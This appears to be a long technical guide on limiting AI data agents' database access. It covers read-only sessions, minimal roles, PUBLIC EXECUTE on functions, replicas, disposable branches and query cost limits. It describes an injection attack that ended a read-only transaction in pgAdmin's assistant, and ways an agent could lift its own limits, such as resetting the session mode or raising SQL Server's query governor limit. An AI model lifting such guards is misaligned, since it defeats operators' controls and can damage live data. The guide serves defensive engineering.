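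If the mode allows no exceptions, it blocks a lot of harmless work. The built-in function `random()` is VOLATILE, so an agent can't use it to pick a random sample of orders. The built-in functions that measure a table's size on disk are also VOLATILE. Every PL/pgSQL function fails, including one that only adds up a customer's spending. If a company keeps its business rules in such functions, an agent limited to plain tables may produce figures that disagree with the official reports.

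Google's extension `google_read_only_session` removes much of this limitation by labeling the built-in functions that Google considers acceptable, along with acceptable functions from other extensions in the database. These include the handlers for PL/pgSQL and PL/v8, the compiled functions through which PostgreSQL runs code in those languages. Customers' own functions can then run again, but any write inside them should still fail because the transaction can't get an ID. Call C would start and then stop at its log entry, as in an ordinary read-only transaction.

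After installing another extension, an operator has to drop `google_read_only_session` and create it again so that it labels the new functions. Dropping it does not remove the labels it has already added, so the exceptions still apply even if an operator drops it to return to the strictest mode.

For most agents that answer questions from data, read-only mode with this extension seems worth its drawbacks. The functions it still blocks are mainly those that affect something outside the query. An operator who needs one of them can label just that function.

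### Locking the session

The Cloud SQL setting has three values. With `off`, the default, the session can write. With `on`, it can't, but any statement in the session can set the value back to `off`, so an agent trying to get past an error could re-enable writes. With `locked`, the value can't be changed until the session ends.

Only `locked` is suitable for text that the operator doesn't trust. A client can include it in the connection string, which contains the server's address and login details, so that the session is read-only from the start. If the server runs an older version of Cloud SQL without this feature, the connection fails, which is safer than connecting without the restriction.

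The lock ends with the session, so it doesn't help if the agent can find the password and open its own connection. An administrator can instead attach the value to a database user, which applies it to that user's future connections. Standard PostgreSQL has no equivalent of `locked`, so its operators have to rely on the account's permissions for a limit the agent can't lift.

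## What does a read-only role prevent?

A read-only role can read certain tables but has no permission to change them. SQL can end a read-only transaction, but it can't give new permissions to the role it runs under, because normally only an object's owner or a superuser can grant those.

### How the database checks permissions

PostgreSQL checks whether the role has permission for each operation a statement performs on each object. Call F needs UPDATE permission on the orders table. Call B needs DELETE on the same table, and also SELECT, because its condition reads the order date. If the role lacks either permission, PostgreSQL rejects the whole statement before it changes any rows. The same checks apply when the DELETE is inside a WITH clause.

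According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, the role that creates an object normally owns it, and at first only the owner and superusers can use most kinds of objects. Other roles need a GRANT. A grant to PUBLIC, which stands for every role, also covers roles created later.

A role that has only SELECT on the tables can't lock rows with FOR UPDATE or take numbers from a counter, because both need further permissions. An administrator can also grant SELECT on individual columns instead of the whole table. If the shop left out `email`, call E would fail, but so would every `SELECT *` on the customers table, so the agent would have to name the columns it wants.

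### A minimal role for the shop

After the failures of its denylist, AWS advised operators to give its PostgreSQL MCP server a dedicated role with only CONNECT, USAGE and SELECT, and to force read-only transactions for that role. Suppose the shop's tables are in a schema called `sales`, which is on the agent's search path. An administrator could then follow the advice like this:

```
CREATE ROLE shop_agent LOGIN;
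GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO shop_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA sales TO shop_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON sales.orders, sales.customers TO shop_agent;
ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

CONNECT lets the role log in to the database. Every role has this permission by default, but the explicit grant remains in effect if someone later revokes the default. USAGE lets the role look up objects in the schema, and SELECT lets it read the two named tables. The role can't read the access log or a payroll table because nobody has granted it permissions on them. The last line sets the default transaction mode, which the agent's SQL can change.

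This role also lacks permission to start programs on the server, which is the most serious action that COPY allows in a read-only transaction. But `shop_agent` can still take advisory locks, change many of its own session's settings and end other sessions under the same role.

An agent that also has to mark orders as shipped needs some write access, and AWS recommends granting only the specific write permissions required. In PostgreSQL, `GRANT UPDATE (status) ON sales.orders TO shop_agent` would allow call F in a read/write transaction, but not call B. The grant doesn't limit the number of rows, so the agent could still change the status of every order in one statement.

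### Why superusers and owners are unsuitable

PostgreSQL skips permission checks for superusers and, according to a contributor to a PostgreSQL mailing list, doesn't check the recorded grants at all. AWS therefore warns against connecting as a superuser, as `rds_superuser` (the administrative role on its managed databases) or as a database cluster's master user. These roles can also read stored credentials and end other users' sessions.

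A table's owner is nearly as hard to restrict. Owners can revoke their own permission to update a table, but they can always grant it back, and nobody can revoke their right to drop the table. A website's database account often owns the tables because it created them when the developers installed the site. If the agent uses that account, it can run call B or drop the orders table.

Roles can also inherit permissions from other roles. In Drake's thread, the account Michael Fuhr used for looking around was a member of his ordinary account, so it had the same write permissions. An administrator therefore has to check the agent's role memberships as well as its direct grants. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* warns that membership in the built-in roles for server files and programs could lead to superuser-level access.

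### The gap at functions

AWS's list doesn't mention functions, but `shop_agent can` run them anyway. When someone creates a function or procedure, PostgreSQL grants PUBLIC permission to run it (`EXECUTE`). In the exchange *"grant usage on schema" confers the ability to execute all user-defined functions*, Bryn Llewellyn found that a role with `USAGE` on a schema could run all the functions in it, and asked whether this was a bug. David Johnston replied that PostgreSQL was working as documented.

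For call C, `shop_agent` therefore needs only permission to execute `customer_summary`, which it has through PUBLIC. The log insert succeeds because it runs with the function owner's permissions.

The table compares the minimal role, without its read-only default, to a read-only transaction under an account that can write. In the last two rows, earlier SQL has ended the read-only transaction, as in the attack on pgAdmin, so the session is back in read/write mode.

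| Call | Read-only role alone | Read-only transaction alone |
|---|---|---|
| B | Refused | Refused |
| C | Runs and adds a log row | Fails at the log entry |
| B, after the transaction has ended | Refused | Deletes the old orders |
| C, after the transaction has ended | Runs and adds a log row | Runs and adds a log row |

An operator who uses both is protected in the first three cases but not in the last. The role-level default that AWS recommends helps in that case because the next transaction also starts in read-only mode, so an attacker would have to change the mode as well. To stop call C reliably, the operator has to revoke permission to run the function.

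Trocinski (2022), in *Why is EXECUTE granted to PUBLIC for all routines?*, called this default grant a security concern, especially for definer's-rights functions. Tom Lane answered that other functions "do nothing callers couldn't do for themselves". He thought that a default of no access wouldn't be useful for definer's-rights functions either, because developers only write them for someone other than the owner to call. He added that changing the default would break existing backup files and was unlikely. Isaac Morland thought that no access would be a safe default but agreed that it would be hard to introduce now.

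Lane's argument holds for functions written in SQL or PL/pgSQL that run with the caller's permissions. It is weaker for C functions, which can open network connections or read files that the caller couldn't reach with SQL. The argument also assumes that the developer had the right callers in mind, but the shop wrote `customer_summary` for support staff, long before it had an agent.

### Revoking and granting EXECUTE

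Revoking EXECUTE from `shop_agent` does not fix this, as *checking your privileges* (2024) demonstrates with two roles. Revoking EXECUTE from the less privileged role had no effect because that role had no grant of its own and was relying on the grant to PUBLIC. Revoking the permission from PUBLIC caused an error for that role, while the other role could still run the function through an explicit grant.

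For the shop, the repair takes three commands:

```
REVOKE EXECUTE ON ALL ROUTINES IN SCHEMA sales FROM PUBLIC;
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE shop_owner
    REVOKE EXECUTE ON ROUTINES FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION sales.order_total(integer) TO shop_agent;
```

The first command covers existing functions and procedures. It also removes the website's and support staff's access to them, so the administrator should explicitly grant those roles access beforehand. The second command uses PostgreSQL's *ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES* to cover functions and procedures that `shop_owner` creates later. An administrator has to repeat it for each role that creates functions. The third command lets the agent run one function that somebody has reviewed.

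Like the security labels in Cloud SQL, these grants form a function allowlist that the server enforces. The server also checks the grants when an operator or a view calls a function. If the view `customer_overview` calls `customer_summary`, an agent that selects from the view needs permission to execute the function, even though the agent's statement doesn't contain the function's name.

Before granting EXECUTE on a definer's-rights function, someone has to read its code. This query lists such functions and their owners:

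```
SELECT oid::regprocedure, proowner::regrole
FROM pg_proc WHERE prosecdef;
```

The reviewer should check who owns `customer_summary` as well as its code. If the owner is a superuser, a mistake in the code can affect the whole server. The shop could instead transfer ownership to a role that can only read customers and orders, add log entries, and do whatever the fraud check requires.

The function may also use the wrong table. By default, PostgreSQL looks for a table name among the session's temporary tables first, and any role can normally create temporary tables. A caller could therefore substitute a temporary table for the one the function expects. PostgreSQL's manual recommends fixing the search path in the function's definition, with trusted schemas first and temporary tables last. It also recommends creating the function and restricting its permissions in one transaction, so that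 other roles can't run it before the restrictions take effect.

The agent's role shouldn't be able to create permanent functions. In June, AWS's *CVE-2026-11400 and CVE-2026-11401* (2026) reported a flaw in two AWS database connection libraries. A user with few privileges could create a function that ran with other users' permissions, and so gain the `rds_superuser` role. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* says the strongest protection is tight control over who can define objects. Coding assistants now write database functions too, and Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL, publishes an *AI Prompt* that instructs them to make functions run with the caller's permissions by default.

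### SQL Server and MySQL

The three databases have different defaults for stored code:

| Database | Who can run a new procedure | Whose permissions apply inside it |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Every role | The caller's |
| SQL Server | Its owner, administrators and roles with a grant | The caller's, but the server skips some checks |
| MySQL | Its creator and accounts with EXECUTE | The definer's |

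SQL Server has a built-in read-only role called `db_datareader`. According to Microsoft's *database level roles*, members of this role can read all user tables and views in the database, and the role does not include EXECUTE. An agent with only this role therefore can't run the shop's procedures unless someone has granted EXECUTE on them to `public`, which every user belongs to. The drawback is that the agent can read every user table and view, including tables developers add later.

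If an administrator grants EXECUTE on a procedure, SQL Server applies ownership chaining. Under this rule, described in Microsoft's *Ownership Chains*, the server doesn't check the caller's permissions on objects the procedure uses if they have the same owner as the procedure. In an example from MSSQLTips' *implementing sql server security with stored procedures and views*, a user without permission on an employee table adds a row to it through a procedure. Ownership chaining should also make `db_denydatawriter`, a role that forbids changes to data, ineffective inside such a procedure.

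According to Microsoft's *Customizing Permissions with Impersonation in SQL Server*, ownership chaining doesn't apply to SQL text that a stored procedure builds as it runs, so the server checks the caller's permissions. Developers can avoid this with an EXECUTE AS clause, which runs the procedure under another account, much like a definer's-rights function.

Many developers use ownership chaining deliberately. sommarskog.se's *Packaging Permissions in Stored Procedures* describes letting users run a procedure that performs one specific action instead of giving them broad permissions on the tables. This would suit call C. A PostgreSQL role with EXECUTE on `customer_summary`, running outside a read-only transaction, could look up customers and create the log entries the shop wants, but couldn't delete an order.

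According to MySQL's manual, stored functions and procedures run with the definer's permissions by default, and triggers always do. An administrator who grants EXECUTE on a whole database so that an agent can run its reports may therefore also let the agent write through many other procedures. The agent's account also shouldn't have the FILE privilege, which gives access to files on the server. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), a bulletin about its MySQL MCP server, calls the server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says that the account's permissions are the effective boundary.

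### One account for many people

A company often gives an agent one database account and lets many employees use the agent. The database then checks the agent's permissions and has no information about who asked the question. Suppose marketing staff are allowed to see customers' email addresses, but a warehouse worker isn't. If `shop_agent` can read the addresses for marketing, it can also run call E for the warehouse worker. The account needs every permission that any of its users needs, so some employees can get more data through the agent than through their own accounts.

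The access log may also stop showing which employee looked up customer 42. If `customer_summary` records the role that logged in, every lookup through the agent appears under `shop_agent`.

The company can instead have the agent log in under a separate role for each employee. An employee's ordinary account may be able to change orders, so the agent should use a second role with only that person's read permissions. This requires more accounts and passwords, and the tool can't share one pool of connections among all employees, but the database can then apply each person's limits without relying on the agent.

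Separate roles also make row-level security useful. Suppose each order names the account manager responsible for it, and the agent logs in as `anna_agent` on Anna's behalf. If the table stores that role's name in a column called `manager_role`, this policy restricts Anna's queries to her own orders:

```
ALTER TABLE sales.orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON sales.orders FOR SELECT
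    USING (manager_role = current_user);
```

With a shared account, `current_user` would be the same for everybody. Some tools therefore switch to the person's role after logging in, or put the person's name in a session setting for the policy to read. This is risky when the agent writes the SQL, because that SQL may be able to switch the role again or change the setting. A guard would have to block both the SET command and the equivalent function.

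Once row-level security is on for a table, PostgreSQL hides every row that no policy allows. But table owners normally bypass the policies, so a function that runs with the table owner's permissions can return rows that its caller couldn't select directly. A view can expose the same rows because it normally reads its tables with its owner's permissions. In PostgreSQL 15 and later, developers can create views that use the caller's permissions instead.

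PostgreSQL also gives no warning when it leaves rows out. If Anna's agent runs call A, it gets the number of her open orders and may report it as the total for the whole shop. PostgreSQL's `row_security` setting can produce an error when a policy would filter the result. It is meant for backups, but a tool could use it for reports that must be complete.

### The cost of keeping permissions up to date

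A minimal role needs maintenance whenever the database changes. If a developer adds a returns table, the agent can't read it until someone grants SELECT. Fuhr noted that such grants are easy to automate, but someone still has to remember to set that up. A read-only transaction doesn't need a list of permitted tables, which helps explain why some teams choose it even though it offers less protection.

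PostgreSQL has a built-in role, `pg_read_all_data`, that can read every table and view, including future ones. Granting it replaces the whole list, but it also gives access to the payroll table. A narrower option is to set default privileges that grant SELECT on all new tables in the `sales` schema. That works well if the company keeps confidential tables in another schema.

Morland described a more thorough method in Trocinski's thread. He wrote a function that resets the permissions on all objects in chosen schemas, and each of his projects has a file that runs it and then grants exactly what the project needs. For definer's-rights functions, the reset also revokes PUBLIC's default access. The shop could run such a file each time its developers change the database, and a reviewer could read it to see what the agent can do.

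If a team forgets to grant the agent access to a new table, the agent gets an error and someone will probably notice. There is no such warning if the team forgets to restrict a new definer's-rights function, because PostgreSQL lets the agent run it by default. A team with little time for maintenance should therefore change that default first.

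## Does running queries on a replica make them safe?

A replica is a copy of a database on a second server, which updates it from the primary server. If the shop's agent can connect only to a replica, it normally can't delete an order from the primary, and a heavy query mostly slows the replica instead of the website. But some kinds of replica accept writes, and a connection meant for a replica can end up at the primary.

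### Replaying the primary's log

PostgreSQL records every change in a write-ahead log before it alters the stored tables, so it can replay the log after a crash. In physical replication, the primary server also sends this log to a standby server, which replays it continuously. The standby therefore has the same tables, functions, roles and permissions as the primary. A standby that also answers queries is called a hot standby.

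According to the PostgreSQL manual's *Hot Standby* page, transactions on a standby never get a transaction ID and can't write to the log. The lack of an ID blocks an INSERT no matter how a statement reaches it, as in Cloud SQL's read-only sessions. Of the shop's six calls, only A, D and E run, the same as in a read-only transaction.

In *PgPool*, a September 2018 message to a PostgreSQL mailing list, Boulet described a standby refusing a write that a proxy had misrouted. The proxy, Pgpool-II, spread his queries over a primary and the standby. One query was a SELECT that called `copy_order_item`, a function containing an INSERT inside a WITH clause. Boulet had put patterns for the function's name in Pgpool-II's list of writing functions, but the proxy still sent the query to the standby. He also tried adding a comment to the WITH statement to keep it on the primary, but that statement was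 inside the function, so the proxy wouldn't have received the comment.

The standby returned the error "cannot execute SELECT in a read-only transaction" because the INSERT was inside a SELECT statement. An agent could easily misread this as a ban on all SELECTs and start rewriting harmless queries. A tool can prevent that by adding a short explanation to the error.

### What a hot standby refuses

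A hot standby is stricter than an ordinary read-only transaction on the primary.

| Action | Read-only transaction on the primary | Hot standby |
|---|---|---|
| SELECT and COPY TO | Allowed | Allowed |
| Changing rows in ordinary tables | Refused | Refused |
| Changing rows in an existing temporary table | Allowed | Refused |
| CREATE, ALTER, DROP, GRANT and REVOKE | Refused | Refused |
| SELECT with FOR UPDATE, or taking a number from a counter | Refused | Refused |
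| Switching to read/write before the first query | Allowed | Refused |
| LISTEN and NOTIFY, which pass messages between sessions | Allowed | Refused |
| Maintenance commands such as VACUUM and ANALYZE | Allowed in a read-only session | Refused |
| Changing session settings, or loading a library with LOAD | Allowed | Allowed |
| Taking an advisory lock | Allowed | Allowed, for that server only |
| Canceling queries and ending other sessions | Allowed | Allowed, for sessions on that server |

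The role also needs permission for each action. The PostgreSQL 16 edition of *Hot Standby* has the same rules, so an operator can expect them to hold across recent releases.

A standby doesn't allow a switch to read-write mode, so running the queries there would have stopped the attack on pgAdmin's assistant from changing any tables. If an attacker ends one read-only transaction on a standby, the next one is also read-only. But COPY TO remains available, so a role with the right privileges can still start a program on the standby's machine.

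An agent's advisory lock on the standby can't block the shop's website, which uses the primary. The agent also can't end the website's sessions from the standby.

### Replicas that accept writes

Logical replication sends the changes made to individual rows instead of the primary's physical log. The receiving server, called a subscriber, is an ordinary database that can accept writes and have its own indexes, tables and users.

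If the agent runs call B on a subscriber, the old orders disappear from the subscriber but remain on the primary. The primary sends only new changes, so it doesn't restore them, and the agent's later counts of old orders will be wrong. Writes can also interfere with replication. For example, if the agent inserts an order with number 5000 and the primary later sends its own order 5000, the subscriber normally stops applying changes until someone resolves the conflict. PostgreSQL 19, released on 19 November (PostgreSQL, 2026), has an option to detect another kind of conflict, in which an update arrives for a row that someone is deleting.

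An operator who uses a logical replica therefore also needs a read-only role. Logical replication doesn't copy roles, so someone has to create the read-only role on the subscriber.

A MySQL replica also accepts writes unless an administrator turns on `read_only`. Accounts with certain administrative privileges can still write under that setting, but `super_read_only` blocks them too. Turning on `super_read_only` also turns on `read_only`, and turning off `read_only` also turns off `super_read_only`. Percona's *MySQL 101* warns that MySQL makes these linked changes without notifying the administrator. Both settings still allow changes to temporary tables.

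These settings apply to the whole server. IGG t (2023), in *Make super_read_only a SESSION variable*, asked MySQL's developers for a version that applies to one session. If an administrator lifts the restriction for a two-minute change, anyone else who connects during that time can write as well. An agent's account should have only read permissions on the replica, so that it still can't write during maintenance.

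### Connections that end at the primary

In SQL Server, an availability group copies databases from a primary replica to one or more secondaries. Administrators can let clients read the copied databases on a secondary, but clients can't change them there. A client that only needs to read can put `ApplicationIntent=ReadOnly` in its connection string. This setting only requests routing to a readable secondary. If the connection reaches the primary instead, the session can still write whatever its account is allowed to write.

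This can happen in a default installation. According to Microsoft's *Configure read-only access to a secondary replica*, the primary accepts these read-intent connections by default and the secondaries accept no connections. Microsoft's *Configure read-only routing for an Always On availability group* explains that clients must connect through a listener, a network address shared by the whole group. MSSQLTips' *configure sql server 2012 alwayson availability groups readonly routing using tsql* found that the listener sends read-intent connections to the primary until an administrator sets up routing.

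Even correct routing may lead back to the primary. Each replica has a list of destinations to use while it is the primary, and according to Microsoft's *Offload read-only workload to secondary replica of an Always On availability group*, that list typically ends with the replica's own address. This keeps reports running when every secondary is down, but it also means an agent's connection can reach the primary without warning. To prevent this, an administrator can set the primary to accept only read-write connections. Microsoft's *AlwaysOn* says the primary then rejects connections that declare read-only intent, so the agent gets an error. In Azure, several service tiers route these connections to a read-only replica by default, according to Microsoft's *read scale out*.

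A proxy that spreads reads over replicas is not a suitable barrier either, because it sends writes to the primary. Pgpool-II sends the primary any text that contains several statements or that its parser considers an error. It can also be set to send ordinary SELECTs to the primary when a standby falls too far behind. An agent that connects through Pgpool-II can therefore run call B on the primary if its role has permission. The operator should connect the agent directly to the standby and keep the primary's address and passwords out of the agent's reach.

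An agent connected directly to a PostgreSQL standby can still gain write access if the primary fails and an administrator or a failover program promotes the standby. PostgreSQL keeps existing sessions open during the promotion and then lets them start read/write transactions, so an agent's session from before the failure can change the shop's live data. A promoted MySQL replica stays read-only until someone changes the settings by hand or with a script. PostgreSQL operators can have the tool run `SHOW in_hot_standby` before each call, but a read-only role is simpler and also prevents writes if the standby is promoted between the check and the call.

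### Effects outside the replica

A standby blocks writes to its own tables, but according to PostgreSQL's manual, functions run on it can still write to remote databases through dblink or act outside the database in other ways. The remote database can be the primary. For example, if the shop's developers wanted call C to work on the standby, they could have `customer_summary` send its log entry to the primary through dblink. The lookup would then succeed, but each call would again add to the customer's count and possibly hold an order.

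PostgreSQL 19 closes part of this gap for `postgres_fdw`, the foreign data wrapper for other PostgreSQL servers. According to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes*, a read-only transaction now passes its status to the remote session, so it can't modify rows there. Every transaction on a standby is read-only, so the change should apply to standbys too. It doesn't cover dblink or functions that contact other services directly, but an operator can block those by restricting the standby's outgoing network connections.

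A physical replica also doesn't prevent disclosure. It contains the same customer email addresses and payroll table as the primary, and call E returns the same list. The agent therefore needs the same narrow SELECT permissions as on the primary. An administrator has to set them on the primary because GRANT and REVOKE don't work on a standby, and the changes then reach the standby through the log. Dropping the agent's role on the primary doesn't disconnect a session already open on the standby, so an administrator has to end that session separately.

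A logical replica can leave out confidential tables, because an administrator chooses which tables to publish. For an agent that only needs orders and products, leaving out the payroll table may protect it better than withholding a permission that somebody could later grant by mistake. PostgreSQL 19 also lets the administrator publish all tables except a named few, but listing the tables to include is safer because a list of exceptions doesn't cover confidential tables that developers add later.

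A replica takes the processing load off the primary, but the agent can still slow the replica down for everyone else. So time and cost limits are useful on both.

### How long queries hold up the log

When someone updates an order, PostgreSQL stores a new version of the row and keeps the old one for queries that started earlier. VACUUM later removes old versions that no query on the primary needs. By default, it doesn't account for queries on the standby, so it may remove a row version that a report there still needs.

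When the record of that removal reaches the standby, the standby can either delay replay until the report finishes, which also holds back every later change, or cancel the report. By default, it delays replay for up to 30 seconds and then cancels the report. The same conflict arises if someone drops a table on the primary while a query on the standby is reading it.

The 30-second limit applies to how long the standby may take to apply changes after receiving them, not to how long each query may run, according to the copy of the manual at begriffs open source. If one report has already used 25 seconds, the next conflicting query gets only about 5, unless the standby has caught up by then. Queries that don't conflict with the changes aren't affected.

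A busy shop's standby would probably soon cancel call D, the join that would take about 46 days. Cancelling it might not solve the problem, because an agent that sees only an error may send the same query again. An administrator can instead set the standby to wait indefinitely for queries to finish, which suits long reports. With that setting, call D could stop the standby from applying changes for weeks while unapplied log files filled its disk.

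The `hot_standby_feedback` setting avoids most of these cancellations. When it is on, the standby regularly reports to the primary which old row versions its queries still need, and the primary keeps them. The primary can't reuse the space those versions occupy, so its tables grow, and its own queries have to read past the old versions. If call D ran for weeks with feedback on, the orders table on the primary would accumulate every row version replaced since the query began, and the website could slow down. According to PostgreSQL's manual, this buildup is no worse than if the query ran on the primary. The setting is off by default, and it doesn't prevent conflicts with commands such as DROP TABLE.

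### Acting on an old row

Changes take some time to reach a replica, even without conflicts. Suppose the agent reads from a standby but sends approved writes to the primary, and the standby is set to wait up to five minutes for long reports.

1. At 14:00:00 a customer cancels order 1001. The website changes its status from `open` to `cancelled` on the primary.
2. The change reaches the standby almost at once, but a long report is holding up replay.
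3. At 14:00:30 the agent reads the order on the standby. Its status is still `open`, so the agent proposes call F, which marks the order as shipped.
4. A member of staff sees the agent's explanation that the order is open and ready, and approves the call.
5. The tool runs call F on the primary, where it replaces `cancelled` with `shipped`.

Nothing in this sequence produces an error. The tool correctly classified F as a write and a person approved it, but both the agent and the person relied on a row that was 30 seconds out of date.

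PostgreSQL 19 has a new command for reading recent changes from a standby. The client gives the standby a position in the primary's log, and the standby waits until it has replayed the log up to that point (PostgreSQL, *WAIT FOR*). The command is mainly for applications that need to read their own writes, because they can record the position right after a change. Imseih (2026), in *Improve WAIT FOR read-your-writes consistency doc*, pointed out that an application isn't guaranteed to see its writes if it supplies a position that is too early. In the shop's case, the website made the change, so the agent's tool would first have to ask the primary for its latest position, and it would be easier to read the order from the primary instead.

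Neither method covers a change that happens after the read, for example while a person is considering the request. The best fix is to put the agent's assumption in the write itself:

```
UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped'
WHERE order_id = 1001 AND status = 'open';
```

If the customer has already cancelled, this statement changes no rows. The tool should report the number of rows changed, so that the agent doesn't assume the update worked.

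### Disposable copies and branches

Sometimes an agent has to write to a database, for example to test a change to a table's structure. An operator can give it a disposable copy, let it make any changes there, and delete the copy afterwards. The operator can create the copy by restoring a backup, or by setting up an extra standby, disconnecting it from the primary and promoting it.

Copying a large database can take hours. Some file systems and database services avoid this with copy-on-write branches. At first, a branch shares all its stored data with the original. When the agent changes a block of data in the branch, the system saves a separate version of that block and leaves the original unchanged. A branch of a large database can therefore be ready in seconds, and it takes up little extra space until the agent changes a lot of data.

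A tool can also use a branch to classify call C, by running it there and comparing the tables before and after instead of predicting what it will do. The comparison would show the new log row and the higher count in `lookup_counts`. For call B, the person approving the deletion could see how many orders it removed in the branch. The test covers only one run on one set of data, so it can miss a write that happens under other conditions, such as the hold placed on a customer's orders at the twentieth lookup.

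Deleting a branch doesn't undo effects outside it. A branch contains the same functions and triggers as the original, along with any passwords stored in the database. If a trigger emails customers when their order ships, running call F in the branch could send a real email. An operator should block a branch's outgoing connections before giving an agent access to the branch. A branch also contains the same confidential data as the original, unless someone removes or masks it first.

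If the shop wants to keep a change, somebody has to make it again on the primary. The shop usually can't replace the primary with the branch, because customers will have placed and cancelled orders in the meantime. The usual method is to run the same SQL again, but the newer data can change the result. A deletion that removed 300 rows in the branch might remove 5,000 on the primary, so the call still needs approval as a write. The tool can run it in a transaction, compare the number of affected rows with the number from the branch, and roll back if the difference is too large.

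An ordinary replica doesn't help if the mistake is noticed only after the commit, because it has usually replayed the deletion within seconds. PostgreSQL lets an administrator set up a standby that applies each transaction after a delay, such as an hour. Someone who notices the mistake within that hour can pause the replay and copy the lost orders back.

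## What harm can a query do without changing data, and how is its cost limited?

A SELECT that changes nothing can still occupy a server for weeks, run up a bill on a cloud service or expose confidential data. Read-only transactions, roles and replicas all let the shop's call D run. They stop call E, which lists email addresses, only if someone has withheld permission to read that column.

### The arithmetic of call D

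At a million pairs per second, call D would take about 46 days to process its 4 trillion pairs of orders. A server ten times as fast would still take more than four days.

The running time grows with the square of the table's size. On a test copy with 2,000 orders, the same join produces 4 million pairs and takes four seconds, so a developer testing the agent there probably won't notice anything wrong.

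The result is also too large to keep. If an order takes 100 bytes, a pair takes 200 and the whole result takes 800 terabytes. Many database libraries collect the entire result in memory before they return the first row. A tool with 16 gigabytes of memory has room for about 80 million pairs, so it would run out in less than 90 seconds. If the tool crashes, PostgreSQL detects the broken connection when it next tries to send a row, then ends the query.

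`SELECT count(*) FROM orders a, orders b` forms the same 4 trillion pairs but sends nothing until it has counted them all. By default, PostgreSQL doesn't check whether the client is still connected while it counts, so the server can keep counting for weeks after the tool has crashed.

A join with a sensible condition can also run for too long. Suppose the agent asks for pairs of orders by the same customer, and the shop has 200,000 customers with ten orders each. The query returns 20 million pairs and takes 20 seconds. But if the website had also filed 200,000 guest orders under a single customer number, those orders alone would produce 40 billion pairs and add 11 hours. The SQL text is identical in both cases, so a guard that only parses it can't distinguish the two.

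Wang and colleagues saw LAMBDA, an open-source data agent, make the same mistake as call D in a test. It joined two tables of 13.8 million rows each without a join condition and stopped responding for 30 minutes. The component that ran its queries could not cancel them.

### Why a row limit doesn't bound the work

Developers often try to prevent large results with a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows a query returns. Its effect on the server's work depends on the rest of the query.

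| SQL text | Rows returned | Pairs formed |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT * FROM orders a, orders b LIMIT 10` | 10 | 10 |
| `SELECT * FROM orders a, orders b ORDER BY a.amount + b.amount DESC LIMIT 10` | 10 | 4 trillion |
| `SELECT count(*) FROM orders a, orders b` | 1 | 4 trillion |

The server can stop early only if it can return rows as it finds them. To return the ten pairs with the highest combined amount, it has to look at every pair, because the last one might be the highest. It also has to look at every pair to count them.

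A tool can also cap the number of rows it returns. The system that Ijaz describes returns at most 50 by default, and shows the language model only three of them when it asks the model to repair a query. This saves memory and keeps long results out of the model's input, but it doesn't reduce the database's work if the tool fetches every row and then discards all but 50. Adding a LIMIT to the agent's SQL is better, but it changes the text after the guard has checked it. PostgreSQL's extended protocol avoids this by letting the client limit the number of rows without changing the SQL.

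If a row cap cuts a list of open orders to 50, the agent may wrongly report that the shop has only 50. The tool can fetch one row more than it will show and, if that row exists, mark the result as incomplete. It should also cap the result's size in bytes, because a single row can contain very long text.

### Planner cost

Before running a query, a database's planner compares the estimated costs of several ways to carry it out. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN shows the estimate for the plan the planner chose, in arbitrary units. By default, reading one 8-kilobyte page of a table in sequence has a cost of 1, and processing one row has a cost of 0.01.

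For call D, processing the pairs alone comes to 4 trillion × 0.01 = 40 billion units. Call A, which counts the open orders, comes to about 50,000 because it reads about 25,000 pages and checks 2 million rows. PostgreSQL has no built-in limit on this figure, but a tool can run EXPLAIN first and refuse anything above, say, 10 million units, which would stop call D before it started.

The planner's estimate is in units that don't convert to a fixed amount of time. A page already in memory takes far less time to read than one on disk, and the same plan runs faster on a better machine or when the server is less busy. Operators have to work out roughly how many units correspond to a minute on their own server. Even then, the estimate can be badly wrong, because it depends on how many rows the planner expects at each step.

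Call D is easy to estimate because it has no condition, so the planner only has to multiply two table sizes. Conditions make estimation harder. Suppose 10% of the cars in a table are Hondas and 2% are Accords. A planner that treats make and model as independent would estimate that 0.2% of the cars are Honda Accords. Every Accord is a Honda, so the true share is 2%, ten times the estimate. Three errors of that size in successive joins would make the final estimate a thousand times too low.

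*Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) revisits a 2015 experiment that measured such errors. The experiment used 113 queries written for a database of films and compared the row counts that several database systems estimated with the true ones. In every system, estimates for larger joins were routinely wrong by a factor of ten or more. In PostgreSQL 9.4, about 10% of the queries didn't finish in a reasonable time because the planner chose bad plans based on wrong row counts.

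That version of PostgreSQL dates from 2014, and the researchers don't claim that their queries are typical of real use, so the 10% shouldn't be applied to a current server. But Leis and colleagues write that estimating row counts still lacks a robust solution, and that methods based on machine learning aren't yet widespread in industry. Planners tended to underestimate row counts on the film queries and overestimate them on a newer set of test queries. A cost limit will therefore let through some queries that use a lot of resources and refuse some that use few.

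Some researchers calculate a guaranteed upper bound on the number of rows instead of estimating it. These bounds are often less accurate than ordinary estimates, but they might work better for enforcing a limit because they never understate the size of a result.

The estimate doesn't reflect how much work a function does. PostgreSQL assigns a function a fixed cost unless its developer sets another, so the plan for call C shows about a quarter of a unit, however long the queries inside `customer_summary` take.

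### SQL Server's query governor

SQL Server's built-in query governor refuses any query whose estimated cost exceeds a limit set by an administrator, according to Microsoft's *Configure the query governor cost limit (server configuration option)*. The default limit is 0, which turns the governor off. The limit is nominally in seconds, but these are the seconds the query would need on one specific hardware configuration. Microsoft calls the cost "an abstract figure" and advises treating it as a relative measure.

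Changing the limit for the whole server takes a special permission, but any member of the `public` role, which includes every user, can change it for a single connection, according to Microsoft's *SET QUERY_GOVERNOR_COST_LIMIT (Transact-SQL)*. Setting it to 0 turns the governor off for that connection. The error for a refused query includes both the estimated cost and the limit, and Microsoft's reference page for that error, *MSSQLSERVER_8649*, gives raising the limit as the remedy. An agent that tries to repair its own errors may well raise the limit unless a guard refuses SET statements.

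### Billed bytes in BigQuery

A careless query to a cloud data warehouse can cost money. As of June 2026, Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing* lists a charge of $6.25 per tebibyte (about 1.1 trillion bytes) of data that queries process, after a free first tebibyte each month. BigQuery stores each column separately and charges for all the data in the columns that a query uses.

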